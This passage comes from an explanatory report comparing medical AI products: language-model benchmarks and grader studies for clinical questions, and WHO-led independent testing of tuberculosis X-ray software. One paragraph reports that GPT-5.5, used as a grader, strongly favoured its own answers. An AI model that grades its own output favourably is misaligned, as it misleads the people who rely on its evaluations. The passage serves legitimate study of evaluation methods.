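Testing the best entries alongside products would make the challenge much more useful to buyers, since it would show whether the software they pay for is better than models they could download for free. In August 2025, Chen said her team was working on such a test with a larger and more varied set of images. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The team also planned to test whether smaller sets of difficult cases, like those the British PERFORMS scheme uses to check radiologists, are as informative as large ones.

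### From exam questions to patients' cases

Early benchmarks for medical language models used exam questions, because a computer can easily mark multiple-choice answers. The best-known set, MedQA, contains questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on it in 2023, a result that *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites as an early sign of human-level performance.

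MedQA no longer separates the leading systems well. In June 2026, Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* that included 500 MedQA questions. TechTarget reported scores of 97.4% for Google's Gemini, 94.2% for OpenAI's GPT, 90.2% for Anthropic's Claude, 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. Claude answered three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence.

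Exam questions also leave out much of what makes medicine difficult. They supply the relevant facts and a list of answers that includes the right one, while a doctor with a real patient may have neither.

OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, grades answers against criteria written by doctors instead of an answer key. It has 5,000 realistic scenarios in 49 languages and about 48,000 criteria in total. The model GPT-4.1 checks which criteria each answer meets. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

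OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. MedHELM, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, combines tests of many kinds of medical work, and some of the tests are based on patients' records.

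### NOHARM: advice on real consultations

NOHARM tests whether a system's advice could harm a patient. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) draws its 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, from questions that family doctors and other physicians sent electronically to specialists at Stanford in 2023 and 2024. Minor details were changed so that nobody could recognise the patients. Each case also has ten variants with altered details that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 test items.

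The researchers built the scoring list for each case by prompting eight language models for good and bad recommendations and merging similar ones. This left 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a particular drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1 (harmful to do) to 9 (harmful to leave out), with 4 to 6 meaning uncertain.

The system under test reads the case and writes free-text advice. One Gemini model matches the advice to the list of actions, and another checks the matching. The score is again an F1 score, but weighted by the severity of the possible harm (1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe).

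Recall = weight of the appropriate actions the system recommended ÷ weight of all appropriate actions

Precision = weight of the appropriate actions the system recommended ÷ weight of all listed actions it recommended

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a case has one appropriate action with a weight of 24, two with a weight of 8 and four with a weight of 1, for a total of 44. A system recommends the most important action, two of the minor ones and one inappropriate action with a weight of 8. Its recall is 26 ÷ 44, or 59%, its precision is 26 ÷ 34, or 76%, and its F1 score is 0.67. If it had recommended all the appropriate actions except the most important one, along with the same inappropriate one, its score would have been only 0.56. (Advice that is partly right, such as the correct drug at a different dose, gets half credit, and uncertain actions count for a third.)

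In the version revised in 2026, the main analysis covers 20 general language models and four clinical assistants, which search medical articles or guidelines and use a language model to write an answer from them. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. Giving no advice would have been such an error in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

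In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted severely to an infusion of the drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised stopping the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the grader found no errors. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the next infusion more slowly, with extra drugs to prevent another reaction.

The four clinical assistants had the lowest rates of severe error, and as a group they had higher F1 scores than the four best general models. OpenAI's did best among the general models.

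These error rates do not predict how many patients would be harmed. The grader usually counts an action as omitted when the advice only implies it, and many of the omissions were of counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway.

Doctors also do not always follow a model's recommendations. In a randomised experiment with 101 physicians, those who could use GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those without AI, but scored lower than the leading models did alone. They exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with the model per case and left out many of its appropriate suggestions, a problem that better software alone would not fix.

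### General models or clinical assistants?

The NYU study reached the opposite conclusion from NOHARM. It compared two clinical assistants, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models outperformed the clinical assistants on MedQA, on 500 HealthBench items and on 100 questions that physicians had put to language models at work. Three physicians from a group of twelve rated each answer to those 100 questions without knowing which system had written it (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*).

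Both companies that lost objected. UpToDate called the sample small and impossible to reproduce, since the researchers had published only some of the 100 questions. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, claiming that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and had not disclosed this. Oermann replied that the researchers had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by the results.

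Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, compared OpenEvidence with newer general models. They used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June 2026, after a language model had reworded them slightly. For each question, a physician in the relevant specialty saw two anonymous answers and said which was better on five criteria, or that they were about equal. In all, 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons. The score for each system is its win difference:

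Win difference = (wins − losses) ÷ number of comparisons

A system that always wins scores 100%, one that always loses scores −100%, and the researchers weighted the comparisons so that every opponent counted equally. These are the results for answers shown without citations:

| System | Accuracy | Clinical utility | Source quality | Verifiability | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 24.7% | 29.6% | 38.8% | 26.2% | 30.9% |
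| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1% | 3.5% | −2.7% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5% | −13.7% | −14.1% | −8.6% | −3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1% | −19.4% | −22.1% | −18.0% | −30.2% |

OpenEvidence's lead is clear but often small in practice. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers that a physician called much better, its win difference for accuracy fell to 9.6%. Win differences also depend on which models are compared. If the researchers had replaced GPT-5.5 with a stronger model, the other three would probably have scored lower even with the same answers.

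The study is only partly independent. None of its authors works for OpenEvidence, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. But OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of the participants already used OpenEvidence, and they favoured it more strongly. Its win difference for accuracy was 33.8% among users and 22.6% among the others, so familiarity explains only part of its lead.

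The source of the questions may explain some of the disagreement with the NYU study. The general models did better on the NYU questions, which came from a hospital's ChatGPT system, while OpenEvidence did better on the questions that Feng and colleagues took from OpenEvidence itself. Doctors may ask the two kinds of system different things. Adam Rodman, a physician and a senior author on NOHARM, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple facts such as a drug dose but takes difficult cases to a general model.

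NOHARM's cases came from neither general models nor clinical assistants. Language models wrote the first draft of its scoring lists, so any bias should have favoured the general models, but the clinical assistants still did better. As of mid-2026, the evidence therefore leans somewhat towards clinical assistants for doctors' questions about patients. NOHARM also has some financial ties, since several of its researchers do paid consulting for Google or Google DeepMind. But Google's models did not come first, and the researchers declared no ties to the clinical assistants that companies have named as participants.

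There is much less evidence about which assistant to choose. Wu and colleagues found no significant differences in severe errors between the four they tested. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) still announced that the company's assistant ranked first, ahead of OpenEvidence, Doximity and Glass Health. A week earlier, OpenEvidence (2026) had highlighted another finding from the same study, that physicians who could use any tool chose OpenEvidence more often than all other outside chatbots combined. This finding shows the tool's popularity but not the quality of its advice.

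### Prompts, answer length and access to information

As with image files, testers can give every language model the same prompt or adapt it to each one. Wu and colleagues tried three versions: the bare case, the case with a request for complete advice in about 200 words, and the same request with a limit of 500 words. The requests raised the general models' scores but lowered those of the clinical assistants, probably because the assistants' makers had already given them detailed instructions. The size of the gap between the two groups therefore depended on the prompt, and a test with only one prompt could have overstated or understated it. The assistants scored higher than the general models with all three.

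Every system also scored lower on variants of a case that differed only in irrelevant details, although the right advice had not changed. The clinical assistants' scores fell less than the general models'. A benchmark with only one version of each case would not reveal this weakness.

Physicians tend to prefer longer answers, as the win differences for accuracy in Feng and colleagues' study show:

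| System | When its answer was the longer one | When its answer was the shorter one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 35.9% | 17.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.1% | −20.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | −25.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1% | −23.2% |

GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, which probably explains much of why it ranked last. OpenAI's models led the general models in NOHARM, so weaker medical knowledge seems unlikely to be the reason. GPT-5.5 might have ranked higher if it had been asked for fuller answers. Length cannot explain OpenEvidence's lead, because physicians preferred its answers even when they were shorter. In NOHARM, subtracting points for excessive length hardly changed the ranking.

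Showing citations may also affect how physicians judge the answers. OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was 35.7% among physicians who saw citations, compared with 24.7% among those who saw only the text. The citations may have helped physicians confirm that an answer was right, or revealed which product wrote it. The two groups were made up of different physicians and the margins of error overlap, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

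Differences in access to information can decide a comparison. A model without web search has to answer from memory, while a clinical assistant can look up the current guideline. Feng and colleagues switched on web search for all three general models, so search access alone does not explain their result. None of the systems in NOHARM could open the patient's record, as a specialist would, and the researchers had to add missing details to some cases. A product that works inside a hospital's record system could therefore be more useful on the ward than its benchmark score suggests.

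### When a model marks the answers

Most large benchmarks use language models as graders to save physicians' time. How well this works depends on the grader's task. In NOHARM, the grader only has to decide whether a piece of advice contains an action on a list that physicians have already rated. Wu and colleagues compared its decisions with those of three physicians on 1,410 actions. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 between the grader and the physicians and 0.78 among the physicians themselves.

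Models do much worse when they have to judge quality for themselves. Feng and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the same pairs of answers that the physicians had compared. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how similar the rankings were. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other.

| Grader | Average agreement with the physicians' rankings |
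|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 |
| All three models together | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 |

GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially for accuracy and clinical utility. The graders mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but not on how to rank the other three systems. With only four systems, swapping one pair changes tau considerably, so the exact values are not very informative.

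A panel of models does not necessarily grade better than a single model. *No-Harm-Jury* cites research in which varied panels outperformed a single large model, and uses such a panel to score answers for harm. But in Feng and colleagues' study, two of the panel's three members agreed with the physicians more than the panel did. *No-Harm-Jury* also cites a study in which each model scored consistently but different models showed almost no agreement on absolute scores, so an 8 out of 10 from one grader cannot be compared with an 8 from another.

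Physicians are an imperfect standard too. When two of them compared the same pair of answers, their agreement (kappa) was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the criteria and only 0.09 for verifiability. Feng and colleagues call most of this agreement moderate to high, but the values seem too low for that description. One physician's opinion of one answer is therefore weak evidence, though averages over more than a thousand comparisons are still informative.

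A tester can check for favouritism by changing the grader. When Wu and colleagues had Claude or Gemini mark the answers, OpenAI's models still performed best among the general models.

### Contamination

MedQA and HealthBench are public, so a model may have been trained on their questions and answers. The NYU study's peer reviewers raised this problem, so the researchers added the 100 unpublished questions. Keeping most of them secret protected the test from contamination, but it also gave UpToDate grounds to call the results irreproducible.

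Wu and colleagues published 30% of their cases in June 2026 and kept 70% private, which lets them check for contamination. A model that has memorised the public cases should do much better on those than on the private ones. To confirm this, they gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the public cases with the recommended answers, and trained the small medical model MedGemma on them. Both models scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the real comparison showed such a gap.

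The method works only while the private cases stay private, so Wu and colleagues asked the makers of clinical assistants for connections that would not store the cases. Feng and colleagues published all their questions, answers and ratings. This lets anyone check the analysis, but a later model could score well on those questions because it has memorized the answers.

### Benchmarks written by a competitor

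OpenAI launched HealthBench Professional together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free assistant for American health professionals. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that, in OpenAI's results, GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and web access.

A company that writes a benchmark chooses the cases, the criteria and the grader, and can decide which results to announce. It can favour its own model without intending to, because its staff naturally test for the qualities they have tried to build. In the original HealthBench, GPT-4.1 was both a grader and one of the two models that OpenAI said had outscored doctors.

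Some evidence suggests that the grading matters more than the questions. Feng and colleagues also had physicians compare answers to 187 questions from OpenAI's HealthBench. OpenEvidence won again, with a win difference for accuracy of 14.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored −8.0%. In the NYU study, where a panel of three AI models marked the HealthBench answers, GPT scored highest. The two studies used different versions of GPT and different samples of questions, so the graders may not fully explain the different results. Still, OpenAI's model had no visible advantage on OpenAI's questions when physicians judged the answers.

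### Products that change without notice

Makers of image-reading products usually give each release a version number, though researchers do not always report it. OpenEvidence has no version numbers, so Feng and colleagues could only say that they tested the version available on 15 June 2026. A company can suddenly change the underlying language model, the search system or the hidden instructions, and customers may not notice.

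A product's score may also depend on how testers access it. Wu and colleagues sent most of their cases through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. They also typed the 100 basic cases into several clinical products by hand. Wherever they had both results, the manual score was lower. The manual tests took place in April and May 2026 and the automated ones in May and June, so the companies may have improved their products between tests. One company said it was updating its product and asked for a second test. If the method of access caused the difference, doctors who type questions into the ordinary website get worse advice than they would expect from the published scores.

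Repeating a test after every update is cheap if a model grades the answers, but Feng and colleagues note that the cost of new physician ratings makes it hard to keep a benchmark like theirs current. A hospital could use automated scores to notice when an assistant's performance changes, and ask its own specialists to compare a few dozen answers before it renews a contract.

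## Tuberculosis: comparison as a condition of endorsement

Most of the comparisons described so far happened once, and companies could sell their software without taking part. By contrast, the World Health Organization (WHO), which has recommended tuberculosis software since 2021, recommends only products that do well in independent tests. Several organisations also keep private collections of X-rays for testing new products and new versions.

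Tuberculosis is a curable bacterial infection, usually of the lungs. Health services missed 3.1 million of the estimated 10.6 million new cases in 2022, according to *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*. X-rays can reveal the disease before people feel ill. In Manila, Médecins Sans Frontières has screened more than 20,000 people with X-rays and software since October 2022. Nearly 5% had confirmed tuberculosis, and more than 60% of those reported no symptoms, as Min, Halton and colleagues report in *Scanned* (2025). Many of the worst-affected countries have too few radiologists to read so many images.

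### Why tuberculosis suits repeated testing

The software scores each X-ray, and people whose X-rays score above the threshold provide sputum for a laboratory test, usually Xpert, which detects the bacteria's DNA. Evaluators comparing the software can use the same test result as the reference standard, which saves them the cost of having specialists agree on thousands of images. Xpert misses some cases, as Codlin and colleagues acknowledged in their Vietnamese comparison.

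A few international organisations also pay for much of the software. One is the Stop TB Partnership, whose Global Drug Facility supplies medicines and equipment to national programmes. A Stop TB Partnership project brought portable X-ray machines and software to seven countries. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2023, it screened over 430,000 people and found almost 14,000 with tuberculosis, according to the Partnership's *Artificial intelligence-powered computer-aided detection (CAD) software*. An organisation that buys for many countries can afford a large test of the software more easily than a single hospital, and companies have a strong reason to take part.

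The Stop TB Partnership has its own archive of 30,957 chest X-rays, which four projects collected between 2015 and 2020 with Canadian government funding. It keeps the images private and invites companies to apply for a test. In one of its evaluations, five products read 23,954 X-rays from Bangladesh, with Xpert as the reference standard. All five outperformed experienced local radiologists. They could also have halved the number of Xpert tests while catching more than 90% of cases.

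Stop TB therefore both tests products and supplies some of them. It doesn't own the software, and a buyer has good reason to look for faults, but a tester with no supply contracts would be more clearly independent.

### The 2021 recommendation

WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* describes three independent evaluations that WHO's expert panel reviewed. The evaluations covered every tuberculosis product with a CE mark by January 2020: Delft Imaging's CAD4TB v6, Lunit's INSIGHT CXR and Qure.ai's qXR v2. The panel did not know which results belonged to which brand.

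The panel compared each product's specificity, at a threshold that caught 90% of laboratory-confirmed cases, with that of human readers in the same studies. The evaluations differed too much for WHO to combine them into one average per product, so the panel saw ranges, which overlapped substantially for software and human readers. The panel concluded that the software was accurate enough to replace human readers of chest X-rays for people aged 15 and over.

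The recommendation also covers other brands if an external test shows that they are not inferior to the original three. This avoided giving three companies a permanent advantage, but WHO published no list of brands that met the condition. By March 2025, more than 20 products were on the market. Min and colleagues warned that buyers might not know how much the products differed and needed more guidance on choosing one.

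### How WHO approved six products

WHO then organised the external test itself. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reprints its account of the process:

1. In 2024, WHO publicly invited companies to submit their software.
2. FIND, a non-profit organisation in Geneva that works on diagnostic tests, assessed the products on its own validation platform.
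3. A WHO advisory group on tuberculosis diagnostics reviewed the results in January 2025.
4. In June 2025, WHO announced that six products had met its performance standards for people aged 15 and over.

FIND's platform holds almost 20,000 chest X-rays from countries in five WHO regions (Arentz and Ruhwald, 2024, *FIND Validation Platform chest radiography datasets for independent CAD evaluation in tuberculosis*). The German government funded its development. FIND does not share the images with developers and removes their access to the platform during an evaluation.

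The X-rays come from published studies, so outsiders can check who the patients were. But a company may have received some of the images during the original study, which creates a risk of contamination. After the Vietnamese test, for example, all twelve companies received the patients' results. FIND has to rule out contamination for each set of images and each company.

WHO's *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025) includes FIND's report as an annex, with separate results for community screening and for screening in health facilities. Typically, fewer than 5% of people in a community screening programme have tuberculosis, and those who do often have early disease that is harder to see. Among people who come to a clinic with symptoms or risk factors, about 10% to 20% have tuberculosis. A threshold that catches 90% of cases in the clinic may therefore catch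 a smaller share in community screening.

One member of the advisory group came from FIND, so the review was not completely separate from the test. Still, the companies neither chose the patients nor ran the software, a degree of independence that most published evidence on medical AI lacks.

### What approval means for a buyer

National programmes can take WHO's approval to mean that a product has reached a minimum standard. WHO does not rank the six products or oblige anyone to buy them. The policy statement includes WHO's usual disclaimer that naming a product does not mean WHO prefers it to similar ones.

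Funders have their own rules, and purchasing did not simply follow WHO's evidence. The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, named CAD4TB, qXR and Infervision's InferRead DR Chest in its *List of eligible X-rays systems and CAD/AI software for TB Screening* (2025), issued ten weeks before WHO's announcement. The list omitted Lunit's INSIGHT CXR, one of the three products behind the 2021 recommendation, and included InferRead, which was not one of them. Programmes could also buy unlisted products that met the Fund's quality rules. InferRead had also entered the Global Drug Facility's catalogue in September 2021, according to *Economic analysis of different throughput scenarios and implementation strategies*.

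The Global Drug Facility is choosing suppliers again. i+solutions' *Diagnostics, Medical Devices and Laboratory Supplies Procurement Notices* (2026) invites companies to apply by 31 December 2026. Those that meet the quality and technical requirements can bid for contracts, and a successful bid may lead to a place in the catalogue.

Approval can also help a company in price negotiations. In July 2026, the global health agency Unitaid and the Clinton Health Access Initiative announced agreements with Delft Imaging and DeepTek, the maker of Genki. Public and non-profit buyers in 138 countries can now pay $2,500 to $2,850 a year for the software for each X-ray machine, down from $7,000 to $12,000. Clinton Health Access Initiative's *Unitaid and CHAI cut cost of AI screening software* (2026) notes that both companies' products are among the six approved by WHO, but does not describe approval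 as a condition of the deal.

### How prequalification differs

WHO also runs a separate procedure, prequalification, which checks whether an individual product is safe, works as intended and comes from a manufacturer with adequate quality controls. WHO's policy process normally decides whether countries should use a whole class of technology. The 2025 assessment made this division less clear because the advisory group judged individual software products.

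| | Policy approval in 2025 | Prequalification (draft of February 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is the product accurate enough for WHO's recommendation? | Is the product safe, well made and accurate enough? |
| Who supplies the evidence | FIND, from its own tests | The manufacturer, in a detailed application |
| What else it examines | How accuracy varies with the setting | Manufacturing quality, cybersecurity, instructions, complaints and recalls |
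| Later checks | – | Audits, with removal from the list for failing the specification |

In the draft specification, WHO (2024) accepts only software intended to replace a human reader, so a product that merely assists a radiologist does not qualify. The manufacturer must state the software version and its release date. If some of the evidence comes from an earlier version, the manufacturer must explain why the changes do not invalidate it. The procedure does not require proof that the software helps programmes find more patients or improves their health, and WHO says the specification is not designed for procurement.

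WHO usually sets policy first and prequalifies products afterwards. In August 2025, it announced a trial of doing both at once for a new class of tuberculosis tests that use tongue swabs (WHO, 2025). The same approach could shorten the wait for software, which companies update far more often than these laboratory tests.

### Twelve products on 774 South African X-rays

WHO's long-standing target for a test used to decide who needs laboratory confirmation is at least 90% sensitivity and at least 70% specificity. Independent researchers have used this target to compare far more products than WHO reviewed in 2021.

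One comparison tested eleven products on X-rays of 774 people from South Africa's national tuberculosis survey. According to the Stop TB Partnership's summary, many had high AUCs, but only one met the target. *Comparing the accuracy of computer-aided detection (CAD) software and radiologists* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2025) later compared twelve products with radiologists from several countries on the same X-rays.

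The target was demanding for this test because WHO wrote it for people who already have symptoms or other reasons to suspect tuberculosis, whereas a national survey also finds people in the early stages of the disease. A product that missed the target in the survey might meet it in a clinic. With only 774 people, the test also can't reliably distinguish between products with similar results, especially in subgroups such as people with HIV.

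### Seven products in seven countries

The largest recent comparison is *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026). It included 3,901 adults in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam who had gone to a clinic after coughing for at least two weeks. With each of seven products set to a sensitivity of 90%, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%.

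CAD4TB had the highest specificity, and qXR and INSIGHT CXR also reached 70%. DrAid, Genki, InferRead and Radify were below 70%. The next table applies these differences to 1,000 people with a cough, 100 of whom have tuberculosis.

| Product | Cases found | False alarms | Laboratory tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB (specificity 73.5%) | 90 | 239 | 329 |
| A product exactly on WHO's target (70%) | 90 | 270 | 360 |
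| The least specific product (30.9%) | 90 | 622 | 712 |

All three products in the table find the same number of patients, but the least specific one needs more than twice as many laboratory tests as CAD4TB. A programme with money for only 400 tests could not follow up everyone the least specific product flagged.

WHO approved Genki in 2025, yet it missed the 70% target in this comparison. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the patients, the standard and possibly the software version differed. But approval doesn't guarantee that all six approved products will reach the target among a programme's own patients.

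Results also varied between countries. An earlier analysis of the same study, with five of the products and 3,927 people, used one threshold per product for all seven countries. At its shared threshold, CAD4TB had a sensitivity of 80% in Tanzania, compared with 90% overall. Lowering the threshold to detect 90% of the Tanzanian cases reduced its specificity to 47.6%, compared with 64% for qXR, so the best product overall was not the best choice for Tanzania. When each country had its own threshold, INSIGHT CXR met the target in five of the seven countries, more than any other product.

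The same analysis helps in choosing between the two products with negotiated prices, Genki and CAD4TB. At 90% sensitivity, Genki's specificity was 64.8% and CAD4TB's was 73.8%, so at the prevalence in the table, Genki would require about 81 more laboratory tests per 1,000 people with a cough. However, CAD4TB returned an error for 91 of the 4,431 people enrolled, about 2%, and the analysis left them out. A programme would have to send such people for a laboratory test or find someone to read their X-rays.

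In the 2026 results, adjusting the threshold could not resolve concerns about accuracy for people with HIV, people aged 50 or over and people who had had tuberculosis before. HIV can make the disease harder to see on an X-ray, and earlier tuberculosis had also lowered accuracy in the Vietnamese test. About 13% of the participants had HIV and 21% had a history of tuberculosis, so these groups are too large to treat as exceptions.

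### When an update changes the product

Even a careful comparison becomes less useful once companies change their software. Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, measured this effect using 12,890 X-rays from three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Of these, 4,308 came from people with a positive Xpert test. They ran two successive versions of both CAD4TB and qXR on Stop TB's server, and the companies had no access to the images before or afterwards.

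| Product and version | AUC | Threshold for about 90% sensitivity | Specificity there |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB v6 | 0.823 | 62 | 61.4% |
| CAD4TB v7 | 0.903 | 50 | 72.8% |
| qXR v2 | 0.872 | 61 | 66.8% |
| qXR v3 | 0.906 | 60 | 74.2% |

The older versions of qXR and CAD4TB, which WHO's panel had reviewed, missed the target of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, but the updated versions met it. qXR had been well ahead of CAD4TB, but the two were almost equal after the updates.

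A better version of the software can find fewer patients if nobody adjusts the threshold. At a threshold of 60, CAD4TB v6 had a sensitivity of 92%. If a programme installed v7 and kept that threshold, sensitivity would fall to 88%. The programme would also save 55% of laboratory tests instead of 43%, and might take this as a sign that the update was working well.

This happened because the new version of CAD4TB distributed its scores differently. The median score for people without tuberculosis fell from 53.0 to 9.6, while the median for people with the disease rose from 81.0 to 97.2. For qXR, the same threshold gave almost the same sensitivity before and after the update. A programme can't tell from a version number whether an update has changed the sensitivity at its existing threshold.

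Qin and colleagues argue that testers should evaluate a new version as if it were a new product. WHO's 2021 recommendation referred to brands that had passed an external test and did not say that each new version had to pass again. The draft prequalification rules are stricter about versions, but they let a manufacturer argue that older evidence still applies. CAD4TB's update shows why a written argument may not be enough, since the company could truthfully have said that v7 was more accurate.

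The Global Fund's list gives no version numbers for the software, so a buyer cannot tell which version the Fund assessed. The July 2026 price agreements include software updates in the annual fee, which saves programmes money but also makes their software likely to change during the contract.

A tester with a hidden archive can publish a new threshold for each version without recruiting patients. Programmes also need local checks. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) says WHO's guidance recommends short studies on a programme's own patients to confirm the threshold, and calls for new checks after any substantial update.

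Small programmes may struggle to do this. Min and colleagues report that many users don't know they can change the threshold, and that WHO's toolkit for setting one locally takes considerable time and money. One solution is for a national body to test products for the whole country. The Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand (2025) tested CAD4TB v7 on 1,012 X-rays from a collection created to represent the Thai population. Its next report, *Performance of Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening in Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), covers a product from the Thai company Cariva under the same project.

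### What other conditions could copy

Some features of this system depend on the disease being tuberculosis, most importantly the use of a laboratory test to establish who is ill. For lung cancer, researchers may have to follow people for years to learn this, and for diabetic eye disease, human graders decide the correct answer. An archive for either condition would cost more per patient and contain more doubtful answers.

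Tuberculosis software is also used for an unusually simple task. It selects people for laboratory testing, often where no radiologist is available, so its stand-alone performance is close to what matters in practice. In a European hospital, a radiologist usually reads the X-ray as well and may overrule the software, so passing a similar evaluation there would be weaker evidence of benefit to patients.

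The concentration of buyers is harder but not impossible to reproduce in richer countries, where thousands of hospitals choose their own radiology software and none buys enough to make every company submit its products for testing. National screening programmes come closer, because a single committee can decide whether clinics use the software at all.

Mammography could also adopt private archives, fixed sensitivity targets, reviewers who don't know the brand names, and the rule that a new product must do at least as well as those already recommended. None of these depends on the disease. Biopsies and follow-up would take the place of the sputum test. The archive would need new images from time to time, because X-rays from 2015 to 2020 may not represent the machines that clinics use today.

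The Stop TB Partnership and South African partners are already trying to extend this approach to silicosis, a scarring of the lungs from inhaled dust that is common among miners. They have invited makers of tuberculosis software to develop products that also detect silicosis. Companies would get access to a set of training images, and the partners would then help validate the results. Silicosis has no equivalent of the sputum test for tuberculosis, so specialists will probably have to agree on the correct answer for each image.

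## What would make comparison routine

Outside tuberculosis, a company can usually turn down a comparison without losing customers, and many do. Rudnicka and colleagues invited 25 companies to the London eye study, and eight took part. Project AIR's *commercial AI for bone age prediction on hand XR* reports that nine of 17 eligible products entered the project's first test. But three of four companies agreed to take part in *A critical comparative study of the performance of three AI-assisted programs*, which tested software for estimating children's bone age. The fourth, VUNO, did not reply.

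| Comparison | Candidates | Took part | Results published by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening, London | 25 companies | 8 (32%) | Yes |
| Eye screening, Tanzania | 26 systems | 4 (15%) | Yes |
| Lung nodules and bone age, Project AIR | 17 products | 9 (53%) | Yes |
| Bone age, *A critical comparative study* | 4 companies | 3 (75%) | Yes |
| COVID-19 on CT scans, Germany | 9 companies | 4 (44%) | No |

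The Tanzanian figure looks worse than it is, because some of the 26 systems did not meet the study's criteria. But the International Centre for Eye Health also reports that several developers declined or did not respond.

### Why companies stay away

Fajtl and colleagues list three reasons that companies gave for withdrawing from the London study:

- They were not confident that their software would do well on the London images.
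- They could not deliver the software within six months.
- Their software did not give a result specific to diabetic retinopathy.

Only the first reason suggests a weak product. The second may have been based on a misunderstanding, since one participant took 269 days to prepare its software and Rudnicka and colleagues say companies had 15 months in total.

Rudnicka and colleagues published the names of all 25 companies. Google Health, Digital Diagnostics and VUNO are among the 17 that did not take part, but the list does not show which company gave which reason.

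The eight participants chose to take part, so their results may not be typical of the market. Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that some companies stayed out for fear of poor results, and that those that took part may have developed their software on patients similar to those in the test. Either would make the average product look better than it is.

However, a product's absence from a comparison does not necessarily mean it performs badly. EyRIS did not take part in the London comparison but entered SELENA+ in the Tanzanian one, where it came second of four in sensitivity and third in specificity. VUNO ignored the bone age researchers but had its bone age product tested in Project AIR.

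### Does anonymity bring in more companies?

Researchers can try to attract companies to a comparison by promising not to name them. In Järlevi and colleagues' Stockholm comparison of brain haemorrhage software, Aidoc agreed to be identified, while the other two companies asked for anonymity, citing commercial confidentiality.

The results are still useful because they show how much products in worldwide clinical use can differ. But hospitals that own one of the two unnamed products can't find out that they have a problem, and hospitals about to buy software can't avoid those products. Järlevi and colleagues acknowledge that the requests for confidentiality made their study less transparent.

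Anonymity may also bring in fewer companies than researchers hope. The German COVID-19 test did not link results to companies, yet a smaller share of companies took part than in Project AIR, which did. Of the five companies in the anonymous American eye study, three later agreed to publication by name in London. The numbers are small and come from different kinds of test, so anonymity may still make a difference, but they suggest that researchers should ask for permission to publish names before offering to withhold them.

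### The theory of voluntary disclosure

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will reveal it, even if no law requires them to. Neither was writing about medical software, so what follows applies their argument to it as an illustration, not a finding.

Suppose five products for the same task are worth $100,000, $80,000, $60,000, $40,000 and $20,000 a year to a hospital. Each company knows what its own product is worth. Hospitals know the five values but not which product has which value, so for each untested product they pay the average value of the untested products. A free test would reveal a product's value.

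If no company takes the test, each receives $60,000. The maker of the best product can raise its price to $100,000 by taking it. The average value of the other four then falls to $50,000, so the maker of the $80,000 product takes the test too. That lowers the average of the remaining three to $40,000, and the third company follows. The fourth would now receive $30,000 without the test and $40,000 with it. Only the worst product stays untested, and hospitals can work out its value from the missing result.

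The chain depends on hospitals treating silence as a bad sign and on the test being cheap. It stops early if either condition fails:

| Conditions | Products tested | Products untested |
|---|---|---|
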